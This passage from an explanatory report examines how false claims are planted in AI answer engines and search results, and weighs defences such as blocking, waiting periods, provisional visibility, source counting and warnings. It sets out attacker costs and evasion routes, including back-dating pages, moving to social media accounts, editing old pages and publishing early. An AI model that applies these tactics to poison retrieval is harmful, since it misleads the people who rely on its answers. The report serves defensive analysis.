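Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between answers, which Full Fact could have measured by asking each question several times before publication.

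OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's use of programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that giving a model a link to a social media post is different from giving it the image itself. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date. After Full Fact contacted it, Google repeated the questions on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini's answers consistently debunked the claims. The fact-checks were already online by then, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

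### Blocking the site, then its other accounts

A search company can act against a whole site instead of correcting its claims one at a time. Under its spam policies, Google can rank an offending site lower or leave it out of results, which should also affect AI Overviews and AI Mode because they use the same index. When Germain asked about his experiment, Google replied that its ranking systems keep results 99% free of spam and that it was working to address attempts to manipulate them. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt covert efforts to influence its tools.

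NewsGuard published its report on the Pravda network in March 2025 and found that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's websites that month. According to The Decoder, Copilot then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site, so its answers still drew on the same publisher.

Even the first change may have been incomplete. In Alyukov and colleagues' test a month later, nearly all the links to Pravda sites still came from Copilot. Microsoft may have blocked only some of the network's domains, or the change may not have reached users in Britain and Switzerland, where the researchers asked their questions. Microsoft may also have blocked nothing, and Copilot's search results may have changed on their own between NewsGuard's tests.

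The move to VK makes blocking harder. An operator can block a Pravda website with little loss to users, but blocking all of VK would also remove legitimate posts from its millions of users. The same is true of Medium, Reddit and Sohu. To avoid this, the operator has to identify individual accounts, which the attacker can replace more easily than a well-established domain.

Search engines faced this problem long before AI answer engines did. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) followed 52 campaigns that manipulated search results to sell counterfeit luxury goods. Brand owners obtained court orders to seize the sellers' domains, but the pages that attracted visitors from the search engine often survived. Many sellers redirected those visitors to a replacement shop and so kept much of their traffic.

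*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked well-ranked websites that criminals had hacked to send search visitors to businesses such as unlicensed pharmacies. The median time to clean a hacked site fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. Yet the share of search results affected rose from around 30% in late 2010 to a peak of nearly 60% in late 2012, and the number of hacked sites grew considerably over the whole period.

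Faster removal can fail in this way because the number of false pages online depends on two things:

average number of pages online = pages added per day × average days each page survives

If an attacker adds ten pages a day and each lasts an average of 30 days, about 300 are online at any time. If search companies and web hosts cut that average to 15 days, the attacker can keep 300 online by adding 20 a day. At the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid, the extra ten posts would cost $10.80 a day.

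## Would delaying or filtering new pages make attacks more expensive?

A waiting period for new pages would probably add very little to the cost of an attack, because an attacker can publish early and let the pages age. It would help most against false claims about breaking news, which lose their value quickly, but it would also delay honest reports of the same events. Filters can raise the cost of a successful claim more, especially if they force the attacker to use something scarce, such as an old website with many links.

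### A trial period with a deadline

An operator can make a new document searchable at once and check it later, or keep it hidden until the check is finished. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a compromise. Their system makes a new document searchable within about three milliseconds and sets a deadline for software to check its source and content. If both pass in time, the document becomes trusted and stays searchable. Otherwise a timer hides it. A document that passes late becomes searchable again as trusted, but no document gets a second trial period.

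The timer runs separately from the checking software, so a backlog of checks can't keep a false document visible. When the researchers made the two share a queue, unchecked documents stayed visible for about five times as long as the deadline allowed.

Tests of the system used collections of 600 old newsgroup posts, with six added false passages written to match particular questions. The deadline was one second, and the checking software had more work than it could handle.

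| Policy | Times a search returned a false passage (median) | Delay before honest documents first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | Almost none |
| Checks after release, no deadline | 34 | Almost none |
| Checks after release, one-second deadline | 7 | 3 milliseconds |
| Checks before release | 0 | 6.3 seconds |

When checks ran late, the deadline cut exposure by about four-fifths. When the checking software kept up, searches returned a false passage three times with or without the deadline.

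This protection also hid honest documents. With the backlog, all six new honest documents in each run reached the deadline unchecked and disappeared. Five returned, typically after 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still hidden when the run ended.

These tests also assumed that the checking software never made a mistake. Xu and colleagues then tried a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 false passages of the kind it was built for, but only 4 of 64 false passages that had natural-sounding text added. It also rejected 65 of 320 honest documents (20%). A false passage that the detector approved stayed visible, because the deadline applies only to unchecked documents.

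The experiment measured times in seconds, in a collection whose operator controls every entry. It stopped at retrieval, so it doesn't show what an answer would have contained. On the open web, checking a page might take days. Suppose an answer engine used each new page for a one-day trial, then hid it until someone checked it. An attacker could publish a new page every day. At the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid, 90 posts would cover a quarter for about $97. That is 90 times the cost of a single post that nobody checks, but still a small total. This assumes that the engine indexes each post immediately and doesn't recognise the repetition. The same trial might also hide an honest small publisher's page after its first day.

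### What readers would lose

A simple waiting period would keep every new page out of answers for a fixed time. The age of the pages engines cite roughly indicates what readers would lose. For *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) collected about two million citations in answers to questions about business software. Among the citations with usable dates, the median page was 5.1 months old for Claude, 6.0 for Google's AI Overviews, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT.

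If the number of citations falls exponentially with a page's age, the share that a waiting period would remove is

share removed = 1 − 2^(−waiting period ÷ median age)

A 30-day wait would then remove about 8% of ChatGPT's citations and 13% of Claude's. Readers would lose less than that, since the engine could often cite an older page that answers the question equally well. For business software, a month's delay would probably do readers little harm.

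Answers on other subjects depend more on new pages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked three AI systems, using models that are now old, to rank consumer electronics and cars. The median cited page was 62 to 90 days old for electronics and 148 to 217 days old for cars. Google's ordinary results were older, at 130 days for electronics and 493 days for cars, so a waiting period would exclude more of the pages used in AI answers than of those in conventional search results.

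The need for new pages also varies by question. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen with 614 questions, mostly about brands and products. The median cited page was 101 days old for the least time-sensitive questions, 52 for the middle group and 18 for the most time-sensitive. The table applies the formula to these results.

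| Questions | Median age of cited pages | Removed by a 1-day wait | 7-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, ChatGPT | 8.0 months | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |
| Business software, Claude | 5.1 months | 0.4% | 3% | 13% |
| Consumer electronics, Claude | 62 days | 1% | 7% | 28% |
| Most time-sensitive, Chinese engines | 18 days | 4% | 24% | 69% |

Zhen and colleagues found that 61% of the pages cited for the most time-sensitive questions were less than a month old, so the formula's last figure is somewhat too high. It is still much closer than the 8% estimate based on ChatGPT's eight-month median.

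Even the 18-day median is a poor guide to news, because it comes mainly from questions about products. Every page about an event that happened this morning is less than a day old, so a one-day delay would exclude all of them.

### Why breaking news is the hardest case

In the tests by Guerra and colleagues, pages tied to recent events had the highest odds of appearing in an answer, at 3.57 times the average after adjustment for differences such as the type of host. This would raise a page's chance of appearing from 30% with an average strategy to about 60%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 8.2. Pages supporting conspiratorial questions had 0.29 times the average odds. Results for the other three strategies, including invented terms, were not clearly different from the average.

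A waiting period for all publishers would keep the false page out of answers, but it would also delay accurate reports, leaving the data void open until both became available together. Exempting established news organisations would let accurate reports fill the void first. The delay would then apply only to others, including new local outlets, independent reporters and witnesses, who may be the only people with first-hand information about an event.

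An attacker could avoid the wait by publishing on an exempt site, or by adding a comment to an old page, as Zhang and colleagues simulated. To stop the second method, the engine would have to delay changes to existing pages as well as new pages. This would also delay corrections unless the operator exempted them, and someone would then have to decide what counts as a correction.

Asking answer engines to prioritise newer discussions seems to increase exposure to planted pages slightly, but the difference is so small that it could easily be chance. When Guerra and colleagues added this request to their neutral questions, planted pages affected 57 of 168 answers instead of 52.

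### Publishing before the wait begins

For topics other than news, an attacker can get around a delay by publishing pages earlier. Guerra and colleagues measured a 31% success rate 25 days after publication, by which time every page would have cleared a three-week delay.

Waiting costs the attacker little. Keeping a domain online for a 30-day wait costs about $2, based on the $25 a year assumed earlier. Leaving posts up on a free platform costs nothing.

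The publisher may also be able to avoid the wait by giving the page a false date. Chen, Wang and colleagues took publication dates mainly from each page's code and text, which its owner controls. They could date only 43% to 93% of the cited pages, depending on the AI system and subject. An engine would therefore need to start the wait on the day its crawler first found the page. That would disadvantage honest publishers whose pages Google discovers late, including the owners of new websites.

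A delay can still raise the cost of an attack if someone finds and removes false posts during the wait. If platforms removed 2% of false posts a day, a figure invented for illustration, about 55% would survive a 30-day wait, and the earlier estimate of $23 per successful claim on an empty subject would rise to about $43. If nobody looks for false posts during the wait, the cost per successful claim hardly changes.

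### How well engines already resist spam

AI search engines already keep out most traditional search spam. For *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam sites that had reached Google's top 50 results. The sites used five techniques: stuffing pages with popular keywords, linking spam sites to one another, redirecting visitors from reputable sites, showing crawlers a different page from the one visitors see, and mixing advertisements into copied text. The researchers then ran the matching search terms three times on each of nine AI search systems.

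| Stage | Share of the remaining attempts blocked | Attempts left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to search | 15.7% | 84,300 |
| The search returns pages | 98.2% | 1,517 |
| The model chooses what to cite | 85.2% | 225 |

Overall, the systems blocked 99.78% of attempts, though some of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the search terms, and in most of those cases it had misclassified the term as a statement rather than a request to search. When the researchers put the systems' rewritten queries into Google, 98% no longer returned the spam site.

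These results don't show that the engines recognised spam. The benchmark contains only spam sites, so it can't show how many legitimate pages the engines would also have missed. Chen and Koudas found that most pages AI engines retrieve differ from Google's, so the engines may have missed some spam sites by accident.

The tricks also differ from a data-void attack. A spam page has to outrank other pages for a popular search term, and rewording the query may be enough to drop it from the results. A page about an invented supplement remains the best match as long as the new query includes the supplement's name. In a second experiment, Chen, Hong and colleagues built 450 test sites and found that adapting a page's wording and layout to AI search could more than double its share of the sites retrieved. They limited the searches to their own domain, so the experiment measured which test pages the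 engines selected, not whether the engines would have found those pages in an unrestricted search.

A filter based on writing quality would have trouble catching such pages. Guerra and colleagues analysed ordinary web pages and found that those with accurate technical terms or statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved by ChatGPT, while those stuffed with keywords had about a third of the odds. But a planted page can just as easily contain invented statistics. Among the planted pages, five such features made no detectable difference.

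Filtering by website would be more effective but also more damaging, because every honest new website would disappear from the answers. If the engines in that experiment had excluded every page on a new site, planted pages would have affected 101 of the 504 answers (20%) instead of 156 (31%). Those 101 answers were all affected by pages on the old domain, so an attacker would need to obtain such a domain, which could raise the price of an attack considerably.

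A list of approved sites would have to be long. Moore and Dunne found that it took about 1,000 websites to account for 80% of citations to independent sites. Three of the largest were YouTube, Reddit and LinkedIn, where ordinary users can post. Such a list would leave out many small specialist sites and still admit some attackers.

### More sources and known sources

An engine could also require several sources before it repeats a claim. Repetition already seems to matter. In the data from Zhen and colleagues, a brand that appeared in only one of an answer's cited pages was mentioned in the answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a brand that appeared in at least 11. Well-known brands appear on more pages, so repetition may not have caused all of this difference.

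A rule requiring two sources for a claim would have stopped a single planted page, but the $14 purchase included 13 posts on five sites. If each post independently had a 20% chance of being retrieved, the chance of retrieving at least one would be 95%, and the chance of retrieving at least two would be 77%. The rule would therefore raise the expected cost per success only from about $15 to $18.

The rule would work much better if the engine counted independent publishers instead of pages, since one seller controlled all 13 posts. To do that, the engine would need reliable information about who published a page and where it came from (its provenance). The seller could get around this by using accounts in different names. A stricter identity check would make those accounts more expensive, but would also exclude honest people who need to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

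Proof of identity doesn't make a claim true, either. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which an insider with valid credentials made a provenance check no better than no defence. Current engines may not favour identifiable publishers. Guerra and colleagues analysed ordinary pages and found that those that clearly identified their author or organisation had 12% lower odds of retrieval by ChatGPT, although this doesn't show that the identification caused the difference.

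A rule requiring independent confirmation would hurt anyone who is first to publish something true. A reporter with an exclusive story, a researcher with a new result or a small company describing its own product may be the only source.

### Warnings

Warnings are gentler because the page stays available. Only 26.8% of the affected answers in the main experiment by Guerra and colleagues carried one, and the rate depended on how the user asked. The researchers put 168 questions in each tone:

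| Tone of the question | Answers using planted content | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 55 | 14 (25%) | 41 |
| Neutral | 50 | 8 (16%) | 42 |
| Sceptical | 44 | 18 (41%) | 26 |

The chance of receiving the claim without a warning fell from 25% with a neutral question to 15% with a sceptical one. Most of this drop came from extra warnings, since the planted content appeared almost as often. Warnings were rarest in Gemini's answers, appearing in only one of its 18 affected answers to neutral questions.

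Showing a warning whenever a claim rests on one source would be easy to justify, but an attacker could try to avoid it by publishing a second page. Research on other kinds of warning suggests that frequent warnings may also lose their effect. Guerra and colleagues recommend flagging thinly supported claims without dismissing little-known perspectives. They think that telling such perspectives apart from planned disinformation may ultimately require human judgement.

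### When attackers gain by holding back

Making attacks less reliable doesn't always discourage them, according to a mathematical model in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025). In the model, two equal sellers share a market and decide each period whether to manipulate AI search. An attack works with probability p and costs c, as a share of the market's value in one period. If only one attack works, that seller takes the whole market. If both work, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because users get worse answers. Once either seller attacks, both attack in every later period.

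Restraint pays if

c ≥ [p − δ(p + (1 − β)p²)] ÷ 2

where δ is the present value of a dollar earned in the next period. If δ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, both chosen for illustration, the thresholds are:

| Chance that an attack works | Cost above which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% of the market |
| 67% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 3.4% |

Suppose an attack costs 6% of the market. If attacks always succeed, both sellers hold back because permanent conflict would ruin the market they share. A defence that halves the success rate makes that conflict less destructive, so attacking becomes profitable. The sellers hold back again only if the defence is much stronger, such as one that cuts the success rate to 20%. Raising the cost of an attack always makes holding back more attractive in the model.

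The model assumes that each seller can see what the other did, which Hu acknowledges is a simplification. It also assumes that sellers offer identical products and never forgive an attack. Even under these assumptions, cheap attacks are hard to deter. A $14 purchase is 1.4% of a market worth $1,000 per period, which is below every threshold in the table.

Someone who invents a disease or a supplement usually has no rival who could retaliate and no shared market to protect, so the reasons for restraint in the model do not apply. Against such an attacker, a defence that lowers the success rate simply makes each successful claim more expensive.
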